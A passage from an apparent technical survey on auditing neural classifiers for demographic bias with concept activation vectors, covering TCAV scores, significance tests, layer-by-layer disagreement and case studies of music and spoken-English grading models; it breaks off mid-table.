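A vector can pass this test and still work well only on the collection of texts it was computed from. In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer computed gender vectors for several language models from short biographies whose gender labels came from pronouns. On held-out biographies, the vectors had an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 means that a vector flags every member of the group and nobody else. Vectors from other text collections scored only 0.45 on the same biographies.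 Part of the drop may come from a difference in what the labels mean, since the other collections record whether a text mentions a gender, not the gender of the person it describes. Even so, 0.91 is weak evidence for a general concept of gender if the vector is mostly detecting "she". Across the study, vectors for gender and religion matched the labels better than vectors for race and disability, so an auditor of race has less accurate vectors to work with.

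High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a classifier vector points in the right direction. In one of Pahde and colleagues' experiments, each class of computer-generated bird had a single defining part, such as a red wing, so the networks had to use that part. Most of the classifier vectors for these parts were more than 90% accurate on held-out images, yet their TCAV scores for two of the networks understated how much those networks depended on the parts.

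A failed test is harder to interpret. The layer may contain no information about the group, the auditor may have used too few examples or inconsistent labels, or the network may encode the group in a way that a linear boundary can't capture. A conference reviewer of *Beyond Genre*, the study of bias in music models, pointed out that a concept failing the linear test may be "even strongly present, just non-linearly".

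In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer tested whether a linear classifier could identify demographic groups from a language model's final-layer activations as well as a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries. They used models from 11 families and eight text collections. The linear classifier was very slightly better overall. The neural network did better on some collections, most consistently on Jigsaw, a set of online comments. Jigsaw has at least ten times as many examples as the two smaller hate-speech collections, and few auditors have that much labelled data.

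Both methods did badly on ImplicitHate, one of those smaller collections, and their scores were almost equal, so curved boundaries can't explain the failure. The labels may explain it, because annotators recorded only the groups a post attacked, not every group it mentioned.

Dialect was the best candidate for information that is really missing. OpenAI's embedding models, generally the strongest in the study, did no better than guessing at recognising tweets in African American English with either method. Several other models scored above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Schröder and her co-authors suggest that this information may not survive to the last layer, which leaves open whether an earlier layer encodes it.

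### Groups that no single direction captures

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) uses an animal classifier to explain why a network can encode a concept without lining it up along a direction. The classifier has to separate tigers, lions, cows and zebras, but its training doesn't require it to put the striped animals on one side. Suppose tigers sit at (1, 1) in a layer with two activations, zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one species from the other three, but no straight line separates the striped species from the plain ones. The difference between the striped and plain means is (0, 0), which has no direction.

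Age could produce the same problem. An auditor might suspect a hiring program of disfavouring both very young and very old applicants. If the activations order applicants from young to old, the two disfavoured groups lie at opposite ends with everyone else between. A vector for "not in mid-career" would then fail to separate them from the rest, even though the auditor could read age perfectly from the activations.

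Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They choose a function κ that is large when two sets of activations are close together and small when they are far apart. For any point **h** in the layer, they compute

ρ(**h**) = average κ(**h**, concept examples) − average κ(**h**, comparison examples).

The concept examples are more densely packed than the comparison examples in the area where ρ is positive. That area could serve as the concept activation region, but in practice a classifier with curved boundaries finds a similar region more efficiently. This works for the four animals because the region for "striped" can consist of two separate patches.

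Tests of the method used networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species. Each concept set and each comparison set had 200 examples, with 100 more examples held out. The regions were substantially more accurate than linear classifiers, especially in the later layers. Those layers have fewer activations, which makes it harder to separate the concept set from the comparison set with a flat boundary.

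Crabbé and van der Schaar also replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's inputs that fall inside the region. They compared both scores with the share of each class that has the concept according to human annotators. The region score's correlation with that share was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for the TCAV score. They conclude that the region score reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully.

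This comparison is less useful for a bias audit than it looks, because the region score measures who is in the class, while the TCAV score is meant to measure how the logit responds to the concept. In the image-search results that Selvaraju and colleagues used for training, 22% of the doctor pictures showed women. An accurate region for "female" would therefore contain about 22% of the doctors, however much the network relied on gender. There is no reason for the TCAV score to match that percentage.

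A milder problem is a direction that exists but is unstable. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observe that a language model's vector for a concept varies with the data and the training run, so they model the concept as a Gaussian distribution of vectors rather than a single one. An auditor can roughly estimate this distribution by recomputing the vector on many samples of the examples.

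### Singer gender and language in four music models

*Beyond Genre* audits only what models encode. It covers four models that turn a recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which developers can use to tag, search for or describe music. MERT and MuQ were trained on music, MuQ-MuLan on music paired with text, and Whisper on speech. The researchers examined whether the embeddings link a singer's gender and language to particular genres.

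They collected 30-second previews of about 22,000 tracks and defined nine concepts: male vocals, female vocals and seven languages. Within each genre, they trained on equal numbers of tracks with and without the concept, so that the "female" vector would not also represent pop. They used logistic regression to compute 500 vectors per concept, each from a different random sample. For female vocals, average accuracy was above 80% in every model except MuQ-MuLan. For Portuguese, accuracy was close to perfect in Whisper, but lower than for gender in the other three models.

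The study's version of the TCAV score is the share of a genre's test tracks that fall on the concept's side of the boundary, computed without logits or gradients. If half the metal tracks have female singers, a perfect "female" vector scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that the vector misclassifies more female singers as male than male singers as female.

For female vocals, MERT scored well below 0.5 for metal, rock and hip-hop, and above 0.5 for electronic music, R&B and soul. MERT gave classical music its second-lowest score, but the other three models scored it above 0.5. MuQ-MuLan had the most extreme scores. For Portuguese, MERT's highest score was for hip-hop, ahead of Brazilian and Latin American music, while Whisper's scores were near 0.5 for most genres.

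The researchers attribute MuQ-MuLan's extreme scores to its training on text, which may have reinforced cultural associations between gender and genre. That is plausible, but a vector's accuracy also limits how extreme its score can be. In a balanced test set, the score can't differ from 0.5 by more than the vector's error rate, so a vector that is 95% accurate for a genre must score between 0.45 and 0.55. MuQ-MuLan's gender vector could therefore score further from 0.5 than Whisper's Portuguese vector, which was almost perfectly accurate.

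All of this assumes that the test sets are balanced, which was the reviewers' main concern. If only 30% of the hip-hop test tracks had female singers, a perfect vector would score 0.3, and the result would reflect the track collection, not the model. The published study states that the test sets are balanced. It also says that, where tracks were plentiful, all those not used for training were used for testing, which would not by itself balance the test sets.

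Even with perfect balance, the scores would not show that any decision about music depends on the singer's gender. The models in the study output embeddings, and someone else has to build the genre classifier or recommender that uses them. That program might rely heavily on the gender direction or give it no weight. A reviewer suggested training a genre classifier on the embeddings, which would have supplied the missing logits and gradients.

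In one experiment that comes closer to a decision, the researchers computed a hip-hop vector for MuQ-MuLan and used it to rank hip-hop tracks, half of them by women. Men were heavily over-represented in the top half, and their share fell steadily as the researchers mixed in more of the "female vocals" vector. When the researchers listened to the tracks labelled "male" that still ranked high, many had female singers, which is good evidence that the vector detects female voices. Men's over-representation in the original ranking is an outcome disparity, and it could come from gender or from differences in style between the men's and women's tracks.

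### Encoded but ignored

Pahde and colleagues give a small example of a network that encodes a concept without using it. The output is the first activation minus the second, and the concept raises both activations by the same amount, so adding the concept doesn't change the output. Anyone who knows the concept's direction, (1, 1), can still look for it in the activations. Labroo and colleagues found the same behavior outside toy examples, in speaking-test graders that encode attributes of the speaker without using them.

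The choice of vector also affects this result. The difference of means points along (1, 1), a direction in which the output does not change, so the auditor correctly finds no dependence. The maximum-margin vector tilts away from (1, 1) by an amount that depends on the noise, and the output changes along it. An auditor who used it could conclude that the network relies on a concept that has no effect on its output.

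## Whether the prediction responds to the group

Once the auditor has a concept vector, the next step is to check whether the output changes along it.

### Conceptual sensitivity and the TCAV score

For a single image, Kim and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity as

sensitivity = **g** · **v**

where **g** is the gradient of the class's logit at the chosen layer and **v** is the concept vector, scaled to length one. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images with positive sensitivity.

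The four photographs in the earlier example gave two vectors for "female": (0.6, 0.8) from the difference of means and about (0.24, 0.97) from the maximum-margin classifier. Suppose the auditor tests the class "nurse" with five new images. The first has the gradient (1, 0), so its nurse logit rises with the first activation and does not change with the second. Its sensitivity along the difference of means is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

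| Nurse image | Gradient | Sensitivity, difference of means | Sensitivity, maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 | 0.24 |
| 4 | (0.1, 0) | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 5 | (0, 2) | 1.6 | 1.94 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.8** | **1.0** |
| **Mean sensitivity** | | **0.552** | **0.611** |

The two vectors give sensitivities of different signs for the third image, whose nurse logit falls as the first activation increases and rises as the second increases. The maximum-margin vector gives the second activation four times the weight of the first, which is enough to make the sensitivity positive. The network and images are the same in both columns, so the difference between 0.8 and 1.0 comes entirely from how the auditor computed the vector.

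### What the score leaves out

The TCAV score counts signs, so it does not depend on how large the sensitivities are. If the four positive sensitivities along the difference of means were 100 times smaller and the third image's stayed at −0.2, the score would still be 0.8, but the mean sensitivity would drop from 0.552 to about −0.034. An auditor who reported only the score would suggest that "female" favours "nurse", even though its average effect would be slightly negative.

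The score also covers only one logit at a time, while the prediction depends on how the logits compare. Suppose that a move towards "female" raises the nurse logit of the first image at a rate of 0.6 and its doctor logit at a rate of 0.9. The sensitivity for "nurse" is positive, yet the probability of "nurse" goes down. With two classes, the auditor can avoid this problem by taking the gradient of the nurse logit minus the doctor logit. (The speaking-test graders that Labroo and colleagues audited output a single number, and for these they used a measure based on cosine similarity.)

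A third difficulty is that the count jumps at zero. An image with a sensitivity of 0.0001 adds as much to the score as one with 1.6, and an image with −0.0001 adds nothing. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how this affects the stability of the results. They proved that a concept vector becomes more stable as the auditor adds random comparison examples, with ten times as many examples cutting its variance by a factor of ten. But in most of their experiments, which covered images, text, tables and combinations of images and text, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant.

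They attribute this mainly to images whose sensitivity is at or near zero, because a tiny change in the vector can flip its sign. They warn that an auditor may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. One of their examples is the concept "female" in a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000.

### Testing against chance

To rule out scores that arise by chance, Kim and colleagues apply a two-sided t-test to the scores from their repeated runs, typically 500, each with a new random comparison set:

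t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

"Two-sided" means the test can detect averages below 0.5 as well as above it. A t-value far from zero gives a small p-value, which is the probability of an average at least this far from 0.5 if the true average were 0.5. Auditors usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides this threshold by the number of tests, in their case two. This lowers a threshold of 0.05 to 0.025.

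The t statistic depends on the number of runs, which the auditor chooses. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.15. With ten runs, t is 0.42, which is far from significant. With 500 runs, t is 2.98 and the p-value is about 0.003. The network's response to the concept is the same in both cases, so a significant result can reflect a trivial effect.

More runs also add less information than the formula implies, because each run reuses the same concept set and the same images of the class and changes only the random comparison set. The test therefore shows whether the score is stable across comparison sets, but not whether another concept set of the same kind would give a similar score.

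Suppose, for example, that the concept set is a random collection of photographs, the same size as each comparison set, so the "concept" means nothing. Suppose also that the logits are a weighted sum of the layer's activations, as in the last step of many networks. Every image then has the same gradient, so each run scores either 0 or 1. With a difference-of-means vector, the score is 1 if the concept set has a higher average logit than the comparison set. By chance, a random concept set's average will usually be a little above or below that of the typical random set, and this difference affects every run because the auditor reuses the same concept set. At a threshold of 0.05, about 36% of such concepts would be significant in the t-test after ten runs, and about 91% after 500.

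Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found a similar failure in GoogLeNet. They chose pairs of concepts and classes that seemed unrelated, such as colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark". Every pair was significant in the t-test, with or without a Bonferroni correction. The correction could not help because it adjusts only for the number of tests and relies on each p-value being correct.

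### Comparing with random vectors

Later work compares a concept's scores with scores from random vectors, made by contrasting one random set with another. The software that Kim's team released already did this. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, note that the published description and the code differ, and they follow the code after consulting its authors. Nicolson and colleagues also test against random vectors and use the average random score at each layer as the reference point.

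This changes the reference point little. Swapping the two random sets reverses the vector, so random vectors should average 0.5 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. A zero does not count as positive in either direction, so it pulls the average down. It matters more whether the auditor compares averages or individual scores. In the example of the meaningless concept, nearly 90% of such concepts would still be significant in a t-test between 500 concept scores and 500 random scores, because that many scores make both averages very precise.

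A permutation test evaluates individual scores instead. The auditor shuffles the labels marking which examples belong to the concept, trains a vector on the shuffled data and computes its score. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the real vector's score. More shuffles make this share more precise but do not push it towards zero. Each shuffle also changes the concept set, so the comparison accounts for chance in the choice of one particular set.

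Pfau and colleagues measured how much of the improvement came from the test and how much from their own sensitivity measure, which uses a finite step instead of a gradient. The table shows how often a texture was significant for "great white shark" under each combination of test and sensitivity measure, before correction for multiple tests.

| Significance test | With finite steps | With TCAV's score |
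|---|---|---|
| t-test | 93% | 100% |
| Comparison with uniformly random directions | 40% | 80% |
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |

The permutation test reduced the rate for both kinds of score, but only combining it with finite steps brought the rate close to the 5% expected at a threshold of 0.05. These percentages are rough because they seem to come from only 15 tests (three textures at five layers), so 13% would be two results. Pfau and colleagues chose the pairs because a connection seemed unlikely, but GoogLeNet may still use texture to recognise sharks.

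A permutation test can also miss real effects. If every image has the same gradient, every vector scores 0 or 1, including the shuffled ones. The test then can't distinguish a real concept vector from the shuffled ones, even if the logit depends heavily on that concept. Pfau and colleagues observed that scores become more extreme towards the output, where the rest of the network is closer to a weighted sum. This is a reason for caution about the ping-pong result, in which the signal for race was stronger near the output. The auditor can avoid this problem by applying the permutation test to the mean sensitivity, which can still differ between real and shuffled vectors.

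Schrouff and colleagues found that irrelevant concepts could reach significance even with random vectors as the reference. They trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, with each bar randomly coloured red or green. The network classified every test image correctly, so colour did not affect its decisions. Its activations still encoded colour, and the sign-based score for colour was significant at two of the three layers. Scores for irrelevant concepts were typically close to 0 or 1, and they flipped from one to the other when the researchers resampled the examples.

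Even with perfect accuracy, colour could have shifted the logits slightly without changing any decision. An auditor who saw only the word "significant" could not tell such a negligible effect from one that decides who gets an interview.

### Many groups, classes and layers

An audit usually involves more than one test. For "ping-pong ball" in GoogLeNet alone, Kim and colleagues show results for four racial groups at ten layers, or 40 combinations. Dividing the significance threshold by two does not correct for that many tests.

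An auditor who tests four groups at ten layers of a classifier with 20 job categories runs 800 tests. Even if the classifier did not respond to any group, a valid test with a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 40 significant results. A full Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05 / 800, or 0.0000625. It is strict when results overlap, as they often will at neighbouring layers, so it makes real effects harder to detect.

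The correction also increases the computation that permutation tests need. With 500 shuffles, the smallest p-value above zero is 1 in 500, far above the threshold of 0.0000625. The auditor would need at least 16,000 shuffles for each group and layer. Pfau and colleagues note that the number of shuffles has to grow with the number of layers, so they tested five layers spread through the network instead of all of them.

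An auditor can reduce the burden by deciding in advance which groups, classes and layers matter. If a complaint says that a program rejects older applicants, the auditor can test age against "reject" at a few chosen layers. Choosing the tests after seeing all 800 results would not help, because the auditor would in effect have run all 800.

### Measuring the size of the response

The simplest way to include size is to average the sensitivities. Kim and colleagues mention that magnitudes could be used but prefer the sign count because it is easy to interpret. In the nurse example, the mean distinguishes the original sensitivities (0.552) from the shrunken ones (−0.034). However, the fifth image alone supplies more than half of the original total (1.6 of 2.76). The mean also depends on the units of the logits and activations, so 0.552 at one layer may represent a larger effect than 2 at another.

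Both the mean and the sign count rely on the gradient, which describes only an extremely small move. Many neurons output zero until their weighted sum becomes positive. If such a neuron is off, the gradient through it is zero, even if a modest move towards "female" would switch it on and raise the nurse logit. The method of Pfau and colleagues, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), therefore takes a step of a fixed size:

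response = p(**a** + α**v**) − p(**a**)

Here **a** stands for the image's activations, α for the step size and p for the class probability that the network's remaining layers compute from the activations. Using the probability also accounts for rival logits, because the probability of "nurse" falls if the doctor logit rises faster than the nurse logit. But the probability changes very little when the prediction is already confident. With two classes, raising the nurse logit by 1 lifts a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.6%. To score a whole class, RCAV again counts signs, so the score can be high even when the responses are very small.

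The researchers tested the single-image version on pictures of lymph-node tissue. They had trained a network on data in which the cancerous tissue had higher contrast, and they measured its true dependence on contrast by slightly changing the contrast of each test image. They then checked how often each method correctly identified which of two images had the prediction that depended more on contrast. At the layer they highlight, which was the gradient's worst, RCAV was right for 92% of pairs and the gradient for 45%, where guessing gives 50%. At three other layers, RCAV was right for 83% to 91% of pairs and the gradient for 68% to 70%. RCAV's finite steps were therefore more accurate at all four layers, but by much less at the three that the researchers don't highlight.

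The auditor has to choose the step size. In the same experiment, steps of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 gave accuracies of 81%, 88%, 94% and 91%, so the choice mattered little there. But a very large step could produce activations that no real image would, and the network's response to them might not reflect its normal behaviour. The same concern applies to steering, which also adds a concept vector to the activations.

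Schrouff and colleagues address a related problem called saturation. Suppose the probability of "nurse" climbs from 50% to 99% as signs of femaleness increase and then levels off. At the image itself the gradient is almost zero, although femaleness produced most of the climb. Their measure, integrated conceptual sensitivity, starts from a baseline such as a plain white image and follows a straight line through the activations to the actual image:

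(distance travelled along **v**) × (average sensitivity on the way)

If the baseline is the same image with a fixed amount of the concept vector subtracted, the integrated measure is the output for the image minus the output after the subtraction, which is a backward finite difference.

For the network that sorted bars by orientation, the integrated measure gave colour a value close to zero and orientation a value near 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones. Schrouff and colleagues then tested the class "basketball" in EfficientNet-B3, an image classifier, because earlier work had suggested racial bias for that class. They made one vector by contrasting men with women and another by contrasting people with darker and lighter skin. The sign-based scores of 0.85 for gender and 0.91 for race looked like strong evidence of dependence, but with the integrated measure, neither vector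 could be distinguished from vectors trained on shuffled labels. The ball and the hoop had clear effects on the same measure.

This result casts doubt on the two high scores, but Schrouff and colleagues say it does not prove the network unbiased. The race vector was only 75% accurate, compared with about 99% for the ball and the other objects, so it may have been too imprecise to reveal an effect. The integrated measure is also weaker when an auditor has few examples for a layer with many activations. In the bars experiment, cutting the number of examples per activation from 30 to 0.1 reduced the measured contrast between relevant and irrelevant concepts from 45% to 15%. The values also depend on the choice of baseline.

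### Counting uncertain signs as halves

Averaging over many runs is one remedy for the jump at zero. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of runs. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue against splitting the data because it leaves each run with fewer examples, which makes its vector noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. In their mathematical model, if a vector trained on all the data has an 84% chance of giving an image a positive sign, one trained on a fifth of the data has a 67% chance.

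They propose training a single vector and replacing the hard count with a gradual one. An image with a clearly positive sensitivity counts as nearly 1, one with a clearly negative sensitivity as nearly 0, and one with a sensitivity near zero as about one half. The auditor judges how near zero a sensitivity is by estimating how much it would vary with different concept and comparison examples. A sensitivity one standard deviation of this variation above zero counts as 0.84, which under their assumptions is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

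In the nurse example, suppose each entry of the difference-of-means vector has an independent standard deviation of 0.2. The third image has a sensitivity of −0.2, but the sign is uncertain, so the image counts as 0.19 instead of 0, and the score rises from 0.80 to 0.84. The fourth image still counts as almost 1 despite its small sensitivity of 0.06. Its gradient and the uncertainty in its sensitivity are both a tenth of the first image's, so its sign is just as certain. This form of the gradual count therefore accounts for uncertain signs but does not measure how strongly the network responds.

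Schnoor and colleagues tested these scores on bird photographs, with ten attributes and ten species. The ordinary score from a single vector varied the most between repetitions. A version of the gradual count designed to match the multi-run average came close to it and varied less, although it needed only one vector. The order of the concepts hardly changed under either method. The way the researchers built the reference vector mattered more, and some scores changed considerably when they gave every species equal weight. This suggests that balancing the concept set better would improve a bias audit more than using a smoother score.

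### What current software reports

Captum, a standard open-source library for interpreting PyTorch networks, gives an auditor a sign count and a magnitude for each concept and layer, but not the p-value described in the published method.

Captum's documentation and code define the magnitude differently. The *Concept-based Interpretability* page describes it as the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities. In the nurse example, this would be 2.96 / 3.16, or 0.94, and it would drop to 0.13 if the positive sensitivities were 100 times smaller. The code computes the mean of the signed sensitivities, which is 0.552 in the original example and can be negative or greater than one.

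The scoring code also uses the trained classifier's weight vector without scaling it to length one. Doubling all the weights and the threshold leaves a classifier's decisions unchanged but doubles the magnitude. An auditor should therefore rescale the vectors before comparing magnitudes between groups, and be wary of comparing them between layers even after rescaling.

Captum's *TCAV Image* tutorial shows how to add a significance test. It contrasts striped pictures with four random sets and computes scores for 50 pictures of zebras. Against the first random set, "striped" scores 1.0 and "random" scores 0.0 at all three layers. Against the second, the scores are 0.98 and 0.02 at two of the three layers. Each pair of scores adds up to 1 because the "random" vector is the "striped" vector reversed.

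The tutorial then runs a t-test between the "striped" scores and the "random" scores. Each random score is one minus the matching striped score, so this is the earlier test against 0.5 with every result counted twice, not a comparison with random vectors. The double counting makes t about 1.4 times as large as it should be. This hardly matters for zebras and stripes, but it could turn an insignificant difference into a significant one when a result about gender is borderline.

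Other tools also leave the test to the user. The `tcav_score` function in PyTorch Concepts returns only scores between 0 and 1, and the score in the Xplique library is the percentage of a class's inputs with positive sensitivity. People who do run a test run it in different ways. *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter, uses ten random sets at a threshold of 0.05 and omits the Bonferroni correction, although it recommends the correction for real use. Two auditors can therefore both report a "significant TCAV score" for the same classifier after using different numbers of runs, reference points and corrections. To judge the result, a reader needs all three and the size of the effect.

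## How the answer changes from layer to layer

Each TCAV score describes one layer, because the auditor computes the concept vector from that layer's activations. A claim of bias concerns the whole classifier, so auditors repeat the measurement at several layers.

In an early layer, the network has computed only simple features such as edges and colours, so a "female" vector there can reflect little else. The gradient, however, covers everything the network later does with those features. In a late layer, the network has combined the features into faces and clothes, and few steps remain before the logit. Kim and colleagues treat late-layer scores as evidence of a more direct influence on the prediction.

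### What each layer encodes

Kim and colleagues measured how accurately concept vectors classified held-out pictures at each layer. Colours were easy to identify throughout the network, while people and objects became easier to identify in later layers. The accuracies set only a lower bound on what a layer encodes, because a better classifier might detect the same concept in an earlier layer.

The TCAV scores showed a similar pattern. Stripes influenced "zebra" in early layers, whereas the influence of race on "ping-pong ball" grew towards the output. This may be because the network has to combine several features before it can represent race, but scores for any concept also tend to become more extreme near the output.

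Speech networks don't follow a simple rule. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports which of 25 successive sets of activations best revealed three attributes of a speaker in each of three networks:

| Attribute | Whisper | HuBERT | Wav2Vec2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| Age, in five bands | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Accent | 17 | 13 | 11 |

In Whisper, age is easiest to read at a later layer than sex, but in the other two networks it is easiest to read at an earlier layer. The best layer can also differ between versions of a network. In the larger Whisper-large-v3, *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that gender could be read most accurately at layer 25, with 94.6% accuracy.

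Some information fades in later layers. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) found that the speaker's identity was easiest to read at layer 6 of an audio language model and much harder by the last layer, but sex was almost perfectly readable from layer 8 to the end.

Further training can also move information within a layer. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) examined Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT before and after further training to transcribe speech. The training reduced the gender information in the last layers and concentrated what remained at the start and end of each recording. In the last four layers, classifiers that predicted gender from activations in the middle of a recording did little better than guessing. An auditor who sampled only the middle would wrongly conclude that those layers had lost all gender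 information.

### Why vectors from two layers are not interchangeable

Nicolson and colleagues asked whether concept vectors from two layers could ever have the same effect on a network. Let **a** be the activations in the earlier layer, and let *f* be the part of the network that turns them into the later layer's activations. The vectors **v**₁ and **v**₂ are consistent if, for every input,

*f*(**a** + **v**₁) = *f*(**a**) + **v**₂

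In other words, adding "striped" at the earlier layer has to produce exactly the same result as adding "striped" at the later one.

Most networks break this condition with a function called a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose *f* is a single ReLU and **v**₁ adds 1:

| Earlier activation | Output before adding 1 | Output after adding 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
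| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three inputs would need three different values of **v**₂, so no single later vector matches the earlier one.

For smooth functions, Nicolson and colleagues prove that the condition holds only if

*f*(**a**) = *g*(**a**) + *M***a** + **b**

where *M***a** + **b** is a linear function and *g* is periodic, meaning that it repeats whenever **a** moves by **v**₁. The proof starts from the requirement that a step of **v**₁ always changes the output by the same amount. The slope of *f* must then be the same before and after the step, so the slope repeats with every step. A function with a repeating slope is the sum of a repeating part and a straight-line part. The straight-line part can't be zero, because **v**₂ would then be zero too.

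A purely linear *f* meets the condition, since a constant counts as a periodic function. A network could in principle also learn a periodic *f*, but its period would have to match the concept vector exactly, which Nicolson and colleagues consider unlikely.

The condition is much stricter than an audit needs, because two vectors can have different effects on the later activations and still raise the same logit. The proof therefore shows that tests at two layers are generally different, but it doesn't show that their scores must disagree.

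The researchers measured the mismatch between the two sides of the equation to see how close real vectors come to being consistent. For "striped" in ResNet-50, the concept vectors matched better than random ones, but some mismatch remained even after they adjusted the later vector to minimise it. They suspect that vectors from different layers represent different components of a concept. When they generated images to match the "car" vectors, the images for early layers showed box-like shapes and those for later layers showed recognisable parts of cars.

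### How often layers disagree

Nicolson and colleagues also measured how often the scores themselves disagree. For each pair of a concept and a class, they took the share of layers whose TCAV score was above the average for random vectors and computed

agreement = |2 × (share − 0.5)|

Agreement is 1 if every layer is on the same side and 0 if the layers split evenly. With eight layers, a six-to-two split gives 0.5.

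| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Average agreement | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs with agreement of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs with agreement of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

If each of eight layers landed on one side or the other by chance, the average would be about 0.27, so the layers agreed far more than they would by chance. But in 14% of the ImageNet pairs, at least a quarter of the layers pointed the opposite way from the rest. The ImageNet concepts were mostly textures, objects and scenery, so the rate for demographic groups could differ.

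In one contradictory case, the class was "solid red squares" in the Elements images and the concept was "cross". Crosses appeared to make the class more likely when tested in one layer and less likely when tested in the next. The shape vectors were more than 93% accurate in every layer tested, so low accuracy can't explain the contradiction. For "tiger" and "leopard" in ResNet-50, stripes had a positive influence in the second-to-last block but appeared to have none in earlier layers. The "striped" vectors were more than 96% accurate throughout.

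In a third case, the concept was a ruler in the melanoma classifier's photographs. The ruler seemed to count towards the malignant class at one layer and against it at another, although the two vectors' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. This case is weaker evidence because the second layer belongs to the last block of ResNet-50. Only averaging and a weighted sum follow that block, so each vector's score there is exactly 0 or 1. The researchers left the last block out of their ImageNet tests for this reason.

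Some apparent disagreements between layers are noise. Schnoor and colleagues warn that when scores are unstable, repeating the analysis can reverse the comparison, especially if the concept has almost no influence.

### Forcing the layers to agree

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing a concept's separate layer vectors with a single one. The method compresses each layer's vector to a common length, trains a network to make vectors for the same concept similar, and merges them. It then converts the merged vector back into a version for each layer and computes TCAV scores as usual.

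The scores become more uniform across layers. For "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019, and the average score fell from 0.463 to 0.373. For "striped", the standard deviation fell from 0.185 to 0.042 and the average from 0.783 to 0.699, which is still well above the average for "dotted".

However, He and colleagues train the merging step to minimise the variation in TCAV scores between layers, so the lower variation is partly a result of that training and doesn't show that the new scores are more accurate. The method could also remove real differences between layers, such as a signal for race that appears only in late layers.

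Their test of deliberate manipulation gives better evidence that the merged vector helps. They altered the "dotted" example pictures slightly so that, at one GoogLeNet layer, the activations resembled those for stripes. The ordinary score for "dotted" at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the merged vector's score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaging the ordinary scores over all layers protected only partially, as the average still rose from 0.46 to 0.75. An auditor who accepts example pictures from the company under audit should therefore not rely on a single layer.

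### Two graders of spoken English

The speaking-test audit by Labroo and colleagues at the University of Cambridge compares two layers in each of two networks that predict a human examiner's score. One network uses BERT, a language model, to score a transcript of the answers. The other uses Whisper to score the recording together with the transcript.

The main data are answers to six short questions about the speaker's background, work or plans. The researchers computed concept vectors from the 1,657 speakers in the training set and checked the graders on 465 others. The BERT grader's scores correlated with the examiners' scores at 0.76, and the Whisper grader's at 0.79.

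Each grader ends in a small network that turns a summary of the answers into a score. In the BERT grader, the researchers examined two successive layers of this network (600 and 20 activations). In the Whisper grader, they examined the network's input (2,048 activations) and its inner layer (64 activations).

The researchers also built vectors for English ability, as a check that the method detects something the graders should use. A2 is the second-lowest of the six main levels on the European scale of language ability. The table shows balanced accuracy:

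| Concept | BERT, first layer | BERT, second layer | Whisper, input | Whisper, inner layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English at A2 or above | 88.1% | 87.4% | 91.8% | 88.8% |
| Female | 57.4% | 51.8% | 85.0% | 61.8% |
| Aged 30 or under | 60.1% | 54.3% | 75.3% | 59.2% |
| Dutch speaker | 66.2% | 65.6% | 88.5% | 70.5% |
| Gujarati speaker | 59.2% | 66.4% | 88.9% | 70.7% |
| Japanese speaker | 50.0% | 50.0% | 73.6% | 50.0% |

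All eight first languages in the study were readable at the Whisper grader's input. At each of the other three layers, the vectors for more than half of the languages failed, usually because they assigned nearly every speaker to the same group. The difference between the graders is plausible because a recording contains pitch and accent, while a transcript reveals the speaker's background mainly through vocabulary and grammar.

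The researchers measured these accuracies on the same speakers they used to compute the vectors. The Whisper input has more activations than there were speakers, so the 85.0% for gender probably overstates how well the vector would work on new speakers. Other studies have found that Whisper encodes gender, so the result is believable, but a test on held-out speakers would be more convincing.

To measure influence, Labroo and colleagues used a method from an earlier study of speaking-test graders. For each speaker, they computed

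1 − cosine similarity(concept vector, gradient of the predicted score)

and averaged the results. A value of 1 means that the vector is at right angles to the gradient, so a small move along it doesn't change the score. Below 1, moving towards the concept raises the score, and above 1 it lowers it.

| Concept | BERT, first layer | BERT, second layer | Whisper, input | Whisper, inner layer |
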